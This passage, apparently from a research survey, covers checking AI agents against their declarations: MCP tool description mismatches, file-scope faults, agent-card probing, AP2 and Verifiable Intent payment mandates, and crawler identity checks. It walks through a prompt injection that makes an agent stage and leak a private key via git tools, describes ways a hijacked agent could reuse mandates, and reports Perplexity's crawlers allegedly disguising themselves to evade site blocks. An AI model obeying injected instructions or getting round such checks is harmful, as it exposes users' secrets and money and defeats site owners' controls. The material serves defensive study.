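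Shi and colleagues then applied DCIChecker to 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the remaining 17,030, which is 11.2 per cent of those and 9.9 per cent of all the tools. Flagged tools appeared on 35 per cent of the servers, but 183 servers accounted for 60 per cent of the flagged tools, so an agent's risk depends heavily on which servers it uses.

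The 97.5 per cent figure overstates the share of mismatches DCIChecker would find in this larger collection. The 400 hand-checked tools were split evenly between those it had flagged and those it had passed, but in the full collection it passed about eight times as many as it flagged. The researchers found five mismatches among the 200 passed tools. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 mismatches among the 15,123 tools it passed. It would then have caught about 83 per cent of all mismatches, and about 13 per cent of described tools would be inconsistent. This estimate rests on only five cases, but the published prevalence is probably somewhat low.

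### What the mismatches were

The most common fault, at 35.4 per cent of cases, was a promised function that the code didn't provide. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8 per cent. The other 39.8 per cent were undeclared functions, tools that did a different job from the one described, and vague descriptions. Each tool is counted once, under its main fault, so at least a quarter of the inconsistent tools did something their developers hadn't declared.

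Some of these undeclared acts would matter a great deal to a user. One developer described a tool as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but the code uploaded the file to an outside service. Another tool, which was supposed only to repeat a message, added a secret key from the server's settings to its reply. A missing function can be just as serious if it is a safeguard. The developer of a trading tool wrote that the user would have to approve each order, but the code submitted orders directly. The developer may have been relying on the client to ask for approval, since the MCP specification recommends that clients request confirmation. The server's code can't show whether a particular client does so.

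Shi and colleagues caution that a mismatch is not evidence of malice, because developers often change code without updating its description. Some descriptions were not written for agents. If a developer supplies no description, the Python toolkit for MCP uses the explanatory comment at the top of the function, which may be a note for other programmers. Mismatches on the same server tended to be the same type, which the researchers attribute to shared templates and habits. But a server built to deceive could show the same pattern, and it is rarely possible to tell from the code alone which explanation is right.

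The reason a tool's description doesn't match its behaviour makes little difference to an agent choosing between tools. The agent can pick a tool with an exaggerated description over an accurately described one, even if the exaggeration was only a feature the developer planned but never built.

### A true description that sets no limits

DCIChecker would have little reason to flag a tool that does exactly what its description says. *My Credentials, Please*, an October preprint by Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), shows how such a tool can still give an agent access to files that the user never meant to share. It uses an example from Anthropic's own MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to the files in a project folder. The tool `git_add` takes the location of a project and a list of files, and stages the files, which marks them for inclusion in the next saved version. A second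 tool, `git_diff_staged`, shows what has changed in the staged files.

An agent might read a web page containing a hidden instruction to stage a file outside the project, such as the user's private login key. If it obeys, it calls `git_add` with that file's path. In the version the researchers tested, the server passed the path to a software library without checking where it led, and the library copied the file's contents into the project's Git database. When the agent then calls `git_diff_staged`, the reply includes the key. A further instruction could then get the agent to send the key to the attacker.

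As intended, `git_add` staged a file and `git_diff_staged` showed the staged changes. The fault was that the description didn't specify which folders `git_add` could take files from. Most users would assume it could take them only from the project. The developers evidently agreed, because the corrected version rejects paths outside it.

Huang and colleagues define the fault as Reach(t) ⊈ B(t; d). Reach(t) is everything an attacker could make tool t read or write by influencing its inputs, and B(t; d) is everything the tool is permitted to read or write in deployment d. This is another completeness check, but the description usually omits B, so the researchers' system, MCP-FSD, has to infer it. A language model drafts a permitted scope from the tool's description, its inputs and the way the server was started, and the system adds any files the code needs to run. For `git_add`, the resulting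 scope allowed reading and writing in the project folder and reading the supporting software.

The system then places a fake credential outside the permitted scope and a harmless file inside it, and runs three tests:

1. It sends the malicious request with no restrictions, and the fake credential must appear in the reply.
2. It sends an ordinary request in a sandbox that enforces the permitted scope, and the request must succeed.
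3. It repeats the malicious request in the sandbox, and the credential must not appear.

`git_add` revealed the credential in the unrestricted run. In the sandbox, it staged the harmless file but got a "permission denied" error for the credential.

Huang and colleagues confirmed 150 cases in this way, 136 of them by finding the exact text of the fake credential in the reply. A plain file path was enough in 144 cases, while the other six required the path to be embedded in a valid document or image file. These numbers don't show how common the fault is, because the researchers started from a catalogue of 21,097 servers and tested only candidates that they could run and already looked suspicious.

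The three tests are convincing evidence that a tool can reach the file and that a sandbox can stop it, but not that the tool had no right to the file. A general-purpose file reader that the user had authorised to open anything would also reveal the credential in the first test, handle the harmless file in the second and be blocked in the third. Whether the result is a fault depends on the tool's inferred scope, and the researchers didn't measure how often their system infers it correctly. The developers of `git_add` changed the tool, which is good independent evidence of a fault. A tool called `read_build_log` is a more doubtful case, because its name suggests a limit that nobody has written down.

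Huang and colleagues propose adding a field to MCP that lists the files each tool may read and write. A client could show the list to the user before approval and then have the operating system enforce it. A checker could also compare the tool's behaviour with the scope its developer declared, instead of guessing that scope.

### Questioning an agent on the basis of its card

Customers of a remote agent often have only its endpoint, the web address that accepts requests, and not its code or a copy to run. *Auditing behavioral compliance*, an August 2026 post from the software company Red Hat, introduces AgentTrust, which turns an agent's card into test questions. The post's example is a weather agent whose only skill is looking up "current weather conditions for cities".

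AgentTrust generates three kinds of question from the card. In-scope questions, such as "What's the weather in Paris?", ask for what the agent advertises. Out-of-scope questions ask for something unrelated, such as scheduling a meeting. Near-miss questions use the skill's vocabulary but ask for something the skill doesn't cover. For example, "How much snow did Boston get last winter?" is about weather, but it asks for a historical total rather than current conditions.

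A language model reads each reply and gives it a text score from 0 to 1 for how well it follows the card. If the tester also has traces, the records of the agent's tool calls, AgentTrust adjusts this score. It halves the score if the agent used a declared tool on a question it should have refused. It sets the score to zero if the agent used an undeclared tool, or if it answered an in-scope question from memory when it would normally have used a tool. The table applies these rules to four questions, using invented text scores.

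| Question | What the agent does | Score from the text | Score with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| What's the weather in Paris? | Calls its weather tool and reports the result | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| What's the weather in Tokyo? | Describes the usual climate without calling a tool | 0.7 | 0 |
| How much snow did Boston get last winter? | Calls its weather tool and attempts an answer | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Schedule a meeting for tomorrow at 2pm | Calls an undeclared calendar tool, then politely refuses | 1.0 | 0 |

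The meeting request would also bring the agent's overall score to zero, because Red Hat treats a single use of an undeclared tool as reason to distrust everything else. A tester with access only to the endpoint would see the polite refusal and give it full marks. The traces that reveal the undeclared tool use come from the system running the agent, so an outsider would have to get them from the operator and trust that they were complete.

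An outside tester can infer some of what the traces would show by checking the agent's answers against other sources. If the agent gives a temperature for Tokyo, the tester can compare it with a weather service. A good match on several days would suggest that the agent was using live data. The tester could not detect use of the calendar tool with a similar check unless the tool left an entry in a calendar the tester could see.

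The card is ambiguous about what is in scope. The skill's description mentions only current conditions, but its tags include "forecast", so a question about tomorrow's weather in Paris is in scope according to the tags and a near miss according to the description. The judge has to choose between them. AgentTrust also treats the card as a complete list of what the agent may do, but the provider may have meant it only as a list of what the agent does well. In that case, an agent that recommends hiking trails near Denver has not contradicted its card. Red Hat acknowledges that such declarations were designed to help agents find one another, not to set enforceable limits.

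Red Hat reports that violations cluster around near-miss questions, but it gives no figures, so readers can't tell how accurate AgentTrust is. The tests cover only single exchanges. The company also warns that the judging model may share the weaknesses of the agent it judges, and that a hostile agent could write replies designed to score well.

### What reading, running and probing can each establish

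The methods differ in how much access they need and in whose records they rely on.

| Method | Who wrote the statement | Who recorded the behaviour | Who compared them | What the comparison would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code (DCIChecker) | The tool's developer | Nobody, since the code stands in for behaviour | A language model | Faults inside external libraries, and the effects of live settings |
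| Running the tool (MCP-FSD) | The developer, with the permitted scope inferred by the system | The researchers' test software | Mostly a program that searches for the fake credential | Inputs that nobody tried, and most effects that don't appear in the reply |
| Probing the endpoint (AgentTrust without traces) | The agent's provider | The tester, who keeps the replies | A language model | Everything the agent does besides replying |

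Shi and colleagues describe a weather tool that answers correctly but also saves each city the user asks about, updates a profile of the user, and reports the query to an analytics service. Someone could find all three extra acts by reading the code, or by running the tool and watching its files and network traffic. A customer who only sends questions to the endpoint would get accurate weather reports and have no reason for suspicion.

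Reading code is also the best way to find behaviour that occurs only under rare conditions. If a tool uploads files only on the last day of the month, a reader can see the instruction at any time, while a tester would have to run the tool on that day or change its clock. Running the tool works better when the fault is in code that the reader didn't open. DCIChecker doesn't follow calls into external libraries, and `git_add` passed its file list to a library that copied files from outside the project.

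A test that checks only a tool's replies can miss unauthorised writes. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this by giving a server called `mcp-architect` a crafted project name, which made it write a file outside its storage folder. They could confirm the fault by inspecting the disk, which a customer of a remote service can't do.

Probing can show that an advertised skill works on the questions asked, and it can reveal when an agent openly takes on work outside its card. These findings are modest, but anyone with access to the service can get them without the provider's help.

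### When a passed test no longer applies

A provider can change a service after someone has tested it. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change, and a server that supports change notices should send them to clients that have asked for them. A client can also store a hash of each description and check it at the next visit. But these precautions detect only changes to the published list, and the provider of a remote server can replace the code behind a tool without changing its description.

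Test results can go out of date within days. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) surveyed MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found that 41.6 per cent of the 464 servers confirmed in one round had disappeared about three days later. Disappearing is different from changing behaviour, but anyone relying on a published test should first check that the service still exists in the form tested.

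The code researchers read may also differ from the code a remote server runs. Padilla lists innocent reasons, such as an outdated version, extra software wrapped around the server, or settings the operator has changed. A dishonest operator could also publish clean code and run something else, and ruling that out requires separate proof of which code ran.

A provider might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. AgentTrust sends its probes as ordinary user messages, but a real customer is unlikely to ask about the weather in Paris, then a meeting, then last winter's snow in Boston. A tester could make detection harder by spreading the questions over several accounts and weeks and mixing them with real requests. This would also reveal some later changes in the service, but it would take longer and produce more false alarms from agents whose answers vary anyway.

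Users have more control over an MCP server that runs on their own computer. They can keep the exact version that someone tested, refuse automatic updates, and run it in a sandbox that blocks access to other files. Even then, a tool that fetches instructions or data from a remote service can start behaving differently while the installed code stays the same.

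## Signed purchase instructions: AP2 and Verifiable Intent

When someone shops online, the merchant and the bank take a press of the "buy" button as a sign that the customer wants the goods. An agent can place the same order, with the same card and delivery address, without the customer pressing anything. The merchant can't tell whether the customer asked for these goods, the agent misunderstood the request, or a hostile web page redirected the agent, and neither can the bank if the customer disputes the charge.

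Two specifications are designed to replace the button press with a mandate, which is a signed, machine-readable record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, in March 2026. Unlike a tool description, which the supplier writes once for all users, a mandate covers a single user's task. Merchants and payment companies can check a purchase against it before the payment goes through.

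### Who signs what

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the order. The merchant sells them, and the merchant's payment processor takes the payment. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what they are about to authorise and collects their approval.

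The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, without a language model, because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and therefore treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker.

Each purchase has two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the merchant's processor and sometimes the card network. Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase the agent has yet to find, and a closed mandate records an exact purchase.

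| Record | Signer when the user is present | Signer when the user is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The final order, with goods and prices | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates, with the limits | Not needed | User |
| Closed mandates, with the exact purchase | User | Agent |
| Checkout receipt | Merchant | Merchant |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Payment processor |

If the user is present, they see the finished order on the trusted surface and sign both closed mandates. According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout can often serve the same purpose, since a person is there to approve the purchase. If the user will be absent, they set the limits in advance by signing open mandates. When the agent finds a purchase within those limits, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones.

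In one AP2 arrangement, an outside issuer that the merchant trusts gives the user a credential and vouches for the trusted surface. In another, the company that provides the agent also runs the trusted surface and signs the mandates with its own key, so the "user's" signature is actually the company's. AP2 requires the company to keep this key where the agent can't access it, which protects the user from a hijacked agent. But the merchant still has to rely on the company's claim that the user approved the mandates. AP2 also allows one company to fill several of the five roles, or all of them, and the records become less independent as the agent's operator takes on more roles.

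### What a mandate can limit

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two limits on the order. The user can name the permitted merchants, and approve lists of products with the quantity to buy from each list. Each product is listed by its identifier, usually the merchant's stock code.

The order has to match the lists exactly. Suppose the mandate requires rᵢ items from list i, and the order contains cⱼ of product j. The merchant's code looks for a way to assign products to lists, where xᵢⱼ is the number of product j assigned to list i, so that:

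- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = rᵢ for every list i
- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = cⱼ for every product j

A product can count only towards a list that includes it. Together, the equations test whether the agent bought everything in the mandate and nothing else, as the deleted-files example required. In AP2's example, the user wants one pair of shoes in either of two styles and one pair of socks. An order for shoes without socks fails, and so does an order for both pairs of shoes.

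AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds limits on the amount, recipient, method and date of payment. For repeated purchases, it can also set a frequency and a total budget. Developers can define further limits, and a checker must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed.

AP2 has no standard field for size, colour or delivery date. A merchant's stock code may distinguish sizes, so an approved list of products can specify the size indirectly. AP2's date limit applies to when the user pays, not when the goods arrive.

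### Linking the records and hiding parts of them

Hashes connect the records. The merchant signs the final order, and both closed mandates include the order's hash, so nobody can use the payment for a different basket. Each open mandate contains the agent's public key, which stops a thief without the matching secret key from using it. Each closed mandate that an agent makes contains the hash of the open mandate behind it, and each receipt contains the hash of the closed mandate it was issued for. In a dispute, an investigator can recompute all these hashes to confirm that the records belong together.

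Selective disclosure lets the agent show each party only the parts of a mandate that it needs. Before signing, software replaces each item that may need hiding with a hash of the item combined with a random value, called a salt. The signature covers these hashes. To reveal an item, the agent sends the item and its salt, and the recipient recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. The salt stops a shop from identifying a hidden item by hashing every product in its catalogue and looking for a match.

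If the user has approved three pairs of shoes from two shops, the shop that makes the sale needs to see only that the user approved that shop and the pair it is selling. It doesn't learn which other pairs the user approved.

The user's price limit is in the payment mandate, so the merchant doesn't need to see it. A merchant that knew a customer would pay $120 might have less reason to charge $95. The protection is weaker if the merchant processes its own payments, which AP2 allows, because the processor may receive the payment mandate with the limit in it.

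### Verifiable Intent's three layers

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a similar chain of signed records, arranged in layers:

| Layer | Signer | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's identity, the last four digits of the card, and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| 2, user present | User's device | The final order and payment | About 15 minutes |
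| 2, user absent | User's device | The limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, user absent only | Agent | The final order for the merchant, and the final payment for the card network | About 5 minutes |

Each layer in Verifiable Intent names the key that must sign the next one, so a merchant can trace an agent's order back to the credential provider. When an agent's operator signs an AP2 mandate, the merchant has to rely on the operator for that signature. Verifiable Intent avoids this by having the user's device sign the limits.

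Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless sign-in, describes the two designs as complementary. AP2 standardises how the parties define and communicate the user's consent, Verifiable Intent standardises how they prove it, and either can work without the other.

Under Mastercard's design, software checks limits such as the amount, payee and merchant when the agent makes the purchase. The product name, brand, colour and size are included only for information. Mastercard's announcement of the system, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), gives buying "a specific item in the right size" as an example of what people might delegate. The size field alone won't catch a wrong size, though a check of the product identifier may.

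### Buying one pair of shoes

In a hypothetical example, a user tells a shopping agent on Monday, "Get me running shoes, size 42, at most $120, by Friday." The user will be travelling and wants the agent to complete the purchase on its own.

The agent finds three suitable pairs at two shops and drafts the open mandates. The user looks over the limits on the trusted surface, approves them with a fingerprint and leaves. Under AP2, the four parts of the request have now become three limits:

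| What the user said | What the mandate contains | What a check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | Three product identifiers, quantity one | The order is for one of these three pairs |
| Size 42 | Nothing separate | The size, if the shop's identifiers distinguish sizes |
| At most $120 | A maximum of 12,000 cents | The amount of the payment |
| By Friday | A latest payment date | When the user pays, but not when the shoes arrive |

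AP2 defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives a limit of 100.50. A developer who followed that example and wrote 120 to mean $120 would set a limit of $1.20.

Suppose the agent tries on Wednesday to buy one of the approved pairs after its price has risen to $135. The credential provider compares 13,500 cents with the limit of 12,000, returns a signed error and withholds the payment credential. The shop would not have caught this, because the checkout mandate contains no price limit. The agent could try to evade the limit by signing a payment of $118 for the $135 order. The credential provider sees only the order's hash, so it might accept the payment, but the shop should then find that it can't collect the full price.

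Now suppose the agent instead buys a pair from the approved list for $118. The shoes are size 42, the amount is under $120, and the payment goes through on Wednesday. Every signature is valid and every hash matches. But these are trail shoes with deep studs, and the user wanted shoes for a road race on Saturday. The user had approved the shoes by name on the trusted surface on Monday without knowing what kind they were.

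Here, the agent wrote the declaration and the user approved it. The merchant and the payment processor recorded the purchase, which makes their receipts better evidence than a log kept by the agent's operator. The merchant's code compared the order with the list of products, and the credential provider compared the payment with the limits. None of these companies could tell that the user had meant road shoes.

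### The intent gap

The trail shoes are an example of the intent gap, because the user authorised the purchase but meant to buy a different kind of shoe. A merchant or bank can test whether the mandate allows a purchase, but the user cares whether they would be happy with it.

The $118 trail shoes are in M but not in W. A pair of road shoes at $121 might be in W but not in M, so the agent couldn't buy them. Narrower limits can exclude more unwanted purchases, but also more wanted ones. A user who is present approves one exact order, so M contains a single purchase and the gap is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear, because people can misread an order or not know enough about the product.

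More cryptography, such as stronger signatures, would make the records harder to forge, but it can't close the gap because the records don't contain W. Two users could sign mandates with the same limits, one wanting trail shoes and the other road shoes, and both their agents could buy the $118 pair. The two sets of records would be the same apart from names, keys and other routine details, so any rule that accepted one purchase would accept the other. Zhao and colleagues' example of two months with identical logs has the same structure.

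Acharya (2025), in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, proposes a system that uses far more cryptography than AP2 but leaves the same gap. A program on a blockchain holds the money and releases it only when a payment fits the user's signed mandate or a policy the user has set. The agent can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the price is within the limit without revealing the limit, and special hardware can show that nobody has altered the agent's code. Acharya claims that an agent can't make a payment the user "did not intend or permit", but concedes that an agent can behave undesirably within its permitted scope, as with the trail shoes, which would pass all of these checks.

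*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes between knowing which agent made a request and knowing whether it may carry out that action for that person. It says people should be able to trace each important action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. Mandates help with the first two. The owner of the trail shoes still needs a way to contest the purchase even though it passes both tests, and a returns policy may be more useful for this than another signature.

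### How far the limits contain the damage

According to AP2's documentation, requiring transactions to rest on signed proof of intent stops an agent from hallucinating and making an incorrect purchase. In the shoe example, however, that proof would support the wrong purchase. The security section claims, more narrowly and accurately, that the limits cap how bad the outcome can be when an agent chooses badly.

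The shoe purchase should risk a loss of at most $120, but only if the agent uses the mandate once. Neither shop can see orders placed at the other, so a hijacked agent could present the same open mandate to both and buy two pairs. AP2 prohibits this and suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. However, that check runs on the agent's side. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of several actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents generally.

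### Asking again, or keeping the original words

One way to narrow the gap is to ask the user again. Under AP2, a merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the user's needs, for example because the request doesn't name a specific product, can require the user to return and confirm, which turns the purchase into one with the user present. The user might well have caught the mistake on a final screen with a photograph and the words "trail running". But the user wanted the agent to finish the job alone, and people who face many approval requests tend to stop reading them, as Anthropic's test of permission requests showed.

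Another way is to keep the user's own words. AP2 does not specify how a request becomes a draft mandate, and its mandates have no standard field for the request. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (*Fortune*, August 2026), Luitel proposes that the agent's provider preserve the request, turn it into limits that other systems can enforce, and have the user approve those limits before work starts. An investigator could then compare the limits with the original words to see whether the agent translated the request wrongly.

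This would settle some disputes. If the user had written "road running shoes", the comparison would show that the agent had dropped a word. The comparison wouldn't help with the request as written, because trail shoes are also running shoes. The provider would also hold the evidence against its own agent, so the user would be wise to keep a copy.

### Records that don't connect

Luitel is mainly concerned about disputes in which every company's records are accurate but nobody can connect them. For example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge, but nothing links the charge to the task.

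The purchase can go through because many websites give an agent standing permission. The user may have authorised the agent to use the account weeks earlier, and the retailer still accepts the access token, data that proves this permission. The retailer doesn't receive the instruction not to buy this shirt, which stays with the agent's provider.

Luitel lists five things that would have to be in place:

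- a verifiable connection between the user's account, the agent and the task
- limits specific to the task
- a link between the records of all the companies involved
- a check before each action
- records that reveal any later alteration

To link the records, he suggests attaching a random task reference to every request. The reference would not authorize anything by itself, and it should expire quickly so that companies can't use it to track people.

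AP2 meets some of these requirements, as Luitel acknowledges. Its open mandates connect the user's approval to a particular agent and set of limits, and the hash of the order connects the purchase to the payment. But this evidence starts at the mandate, so it doesn't include the conversation in which the user said what to buy, or said not to buy anything.

A mandate would have stopped the shirt purchase if the retailer had required one, because the user would never have signed it. Mandates have no effect at a shop that doesn't ask for them. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which sets out how to use AP2 with a companion standard for online shops, prevents either side from returning to an ordinary checkout once they have agreed to use mandates in a session. It can't stop an agent from going to another shop's website and checking out as a person would, and that shop has no reason to ask for a mandate if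 the agent doesn't identify itself. A valid mandate is therefore evidence that the user authorised one purchase, but it doesn't show whether the agent made others.

Luitel also objects that AP2 doesn't determine who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records, or how anyone would retrieve them. AP2 is meant to supply evidence that helps payment networks set their own liability rules. The specification openly leaves out retention and retrieval. It says that an automatic way to fetch a checkout mandate, using the transaction number in the payment mandate, would be very useful, but it doesn't define one. A customer in a dispute might therefore depend on the merchant or the agent's provider to produce the checkout mandate, and either could be the opposing party.

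Legislation may not fill these gaps soon. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records. According to Luitel, the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence that connects the different companies' systems.

### Present status and evidence

Google said more than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The launch version had an intent mandate for the user's request, a cart mandate for the final basket and a payment mandate. Version 0.2 has only a checkout mandate and a payment mandate.

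Google has since handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, where two working groups are continuing to develop it. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent to the Alliance as well, but still labels the specification a draft, version 0.1. Both designs could change considerably before they are finalized as standards.

Corporate support and published code don't show that people are buying things this way. AP2's sample programs use stand-ins for the payment companies, so running them moves no money. According to AP2's documentation, purchases that users fully delegate to agents are expected "in the near future". In March, Fourez wrote that Mastercard planned to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, its own system for agents' purchases, in the coming months.

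The claims about results come from companies with an interest in the technology. Fourez writes that a clear audit trail will let the parties resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". In the same announcement, an executive at Fiserv, a payments company that is integrating with Agent Pay, says that Verifiable Intent helps merchants reduce fraud and do better in disputes. Neither the announcement nor Kaushik's post about the handover to FIDO gives figures for fraud, errors or disputes. Acharya's evaluation is independent of both companies, but he evaluates his own design, and he does so by reasoning about possible attacks, without measurements.

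A count of rejected payments would show how often mandates stop purchases like the $135 shoes, but it would not include purchases like the $118 pair. To measure the intent gap, researchers would need to ask buyers whether purchases that passed every check matched what they meant. Return rates would be easier to collect but a rougher measure, since people also return goods they chose themselves.

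## Web crawlers and shopping agents: checking a declared identity from outside

A shop can ask an agent for a mandate only if it knows the customer is an agent. Websites have this problem with every program that visits them. A site can't see the operator's records, and the operator may not want to help. The site can still read the visitor's description of itself, log its requests, and sometimes find out where the site's content ends up.

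### How visitors and websites state their terms

A crawler is a program that collects web pages automatically. With each request it sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. Perplexity, whose AI search engine answers questions using web pages, has two declared crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Operators can also publish the internet addresses their crawlers use, so that a site can check whether a request labeled PerplexityBot comes from one of Perplexity's addresses.

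Any program can copy another's user-agent string. Address lists go out of date because cloud companies share addresses among customers and reassign them, as Rijo explains in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026). The lists also help only against impostors, because a crawler that sends an ordinary browser's user-agent string from an unlisted address makes no claim about its identity that the site can check.

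Websites use robots.txt, a text file, to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. It can address all crawlers or only named ones. Srinivasan (2026) points out in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* that compliance is voluntary and the file is not a contract. To enforce its restrictions, a site needs a firewall, which refuses requests that match its rules. But a rule against the name PerplexityBot stops only visitors that use that name. Srinivasan mentions reports that companies including Anthropic and Perplexity renamed their crawlers after the old names appeared on blocklists.

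### Cloudflare's unlisted websites

Cloudflare relays traffic for many websites and filters out unwanted visitors, so it can log a crawler's requests without help from the crawler's operator. In August 2025, *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* described a test that Corral, Singhal and colleagues had run for Cloudflare. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still access their pages after they had banned both of its declared crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules.

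The researchers bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and kept them private. They used robots.txt files to disallow all bots from every page, and firewall rules to block Perplexity's two declared crawlers. When they then asked Perplexity about the sites, it described their content in detail.

Perplexity seems, from Cloudflare's logs, to have got the content through requests that didn't identify its crawler. When the firewall refused the declared crawler, other requests arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac. They came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges, and they switched between addresses and networks. When Cloudflare blocked these requests too, Perplexity drew on other websites, and its answers no longer included the specific details.

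Corral and colleagues used machine learning and network signals to recognise the same undeclared crawler across tens of thousands of domains. They estimated that it made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared Perplexity-User. On those figures, between 11 and 23 per cent of the combined requests were undeclared.

In the same test, however, ChatGPT's crawler read robots.txt and stopped. When the researchers lifted the ban and served a block page instead, it stopped again, and they saw no other crawler follow it. That absence makes it less likely that the Chrome-like visitors were scanners that turn up at every new website. The comparison would be stronger if the researchers had also reported ChatGPT's answers, because a detailed answer would have exposed a crawler that Cloudflare failed to recognise in its logs.

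### What the new domains rule out

Perplexity could describe a banned page on an established website without visiting it. It might have a copy from before the ban, or it might find the text in a search engine's extract or on another site that quoted it. The page might also have been in the language model's training data. None of these is possible with a new page, so somebody must have fetched the content after the researchers put it online.

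The domains alone don't show who fetched the text. Perplexity could have paid another company to visit the sites. Public records of security certificates often list new domains, so an unrelated crawler could also have found the sites and passed the text on. But Perplexity's answers got worse when Cloudflare blocked the Chrome-like visitors, which is good evidence that those visitors were supplying text for the answers, though it doesn't show who ran them.

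A more precise version of the test would show each visitor a slightly different page. The wording of Perplexity's answer would then reveal which visit it came from.

The domains also don't show why anyone fetched the pages. The researchers named the sites in their questions, so the visits could have been responses to a user's request rather than part of a routine crawl. Perplexity based its defence on this distinction.

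### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) contrasts crawlers that index the web with assistants that act for a user. It says such assistants "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific", a passage quoted in Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet*. Perplexity also called Cloudflare's systems "fundamentally inadequate for distinguishing between legitimate AI assistants and actual threats". According to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*, Perplexity alleged that up to 6 million of the daily requests were unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents.

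It is reasonable to distinguish crawling from assisting. Someone who asks an assistant to read a page is doing much the same as someone who opens it in a browser, and whether a ban on crawlers should cover such visits is debatable. But the test sites had also blocked Perplexity-User by name. A user's request might justify a visit under that name, but it doesn't explain why the next visitor identified itself as Chrome. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* likewise concluded that the reply reframed the central claim without disputing it.

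The BrowserBase objection weakens Cloudflare's figure of 3 to 6 million requests more than its test-domain results. Cloudflare reached that figure by recognising similar traffic, which might have included requests that BrowserBase made for other customers. Those customers had little reason to visit the test domains. BrowserBase's records could show how much of the traffic it carried for Perplexity. Cloudflare published totals and screenshots but not the underlying logs, so readers cannot check its attribution.

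The estimate could also be too low. Cloudflare says its detection system scored all the undeclared activity it observed as automated, but a crawler that passed for a person wouldn't have been counted.

Cloudflare sells bot blocking, and its post explains how its products stop the crawler. A month earlier, the company had begun privately testing a system for charging crawlers, which works only if crawlers identify themselves. Perplexity had just as strong an interest in denying the findings. Anyone with a few new domains could repeat the test, but Corral and colleagues expected Perplexity's behaviour to change once they published, so a later test that found nothing wouldn't refute theirs. Perplexity likely used bots that posed as Chrome to get content from sites that had refused its declared crawlers. It is much less certain how often this happened elsewhere.

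### Signing each request

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, makes a declared identity harder to fake. As Rijo describes it, the protocol has three steps:

1. The operator creates a secret key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. The agent signs each request and adds three lines to it: the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and a pointer to the public key.
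3. The website, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A valid signature ties the request to the domain that published the key. It must cover the name of the site receiving the request, so nobody can reuse it at a different site. Covering the page's address is optional, but if that is left out, anyone who captures the signature can attach it to a request for another page on the same site until it expires. The draft standard recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether it has already seen a signature.

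If a thief copies the secret key, the operator can only remove the public key from its domain and wait for each checker to refresh its stored copy. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the operator is trustworthy, since anybody can buy a domain, publish a key on it, and sign requests.

Several large companies already use the protocol, but it isn't yet a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, approved a working group in October 2025. The group's charter page, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, gives April 2026 as the target for submitting specifications, but the group didn't adopt a draft until 1 September.

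OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Google signs some of its own agent's requests. In October, the bot-detection company DataDome noticed that a small number of Meta's requests were signed, including some from Muse, an assistant that browses and shops for its users. Meta had not announced the change, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). So much traffic is still unsigned that a site can't treat a missing signature as proof of an impostor. Google advises sites to keep relying on IP addresses and use signatures as an extra check, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*.

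### What the caller does with the content

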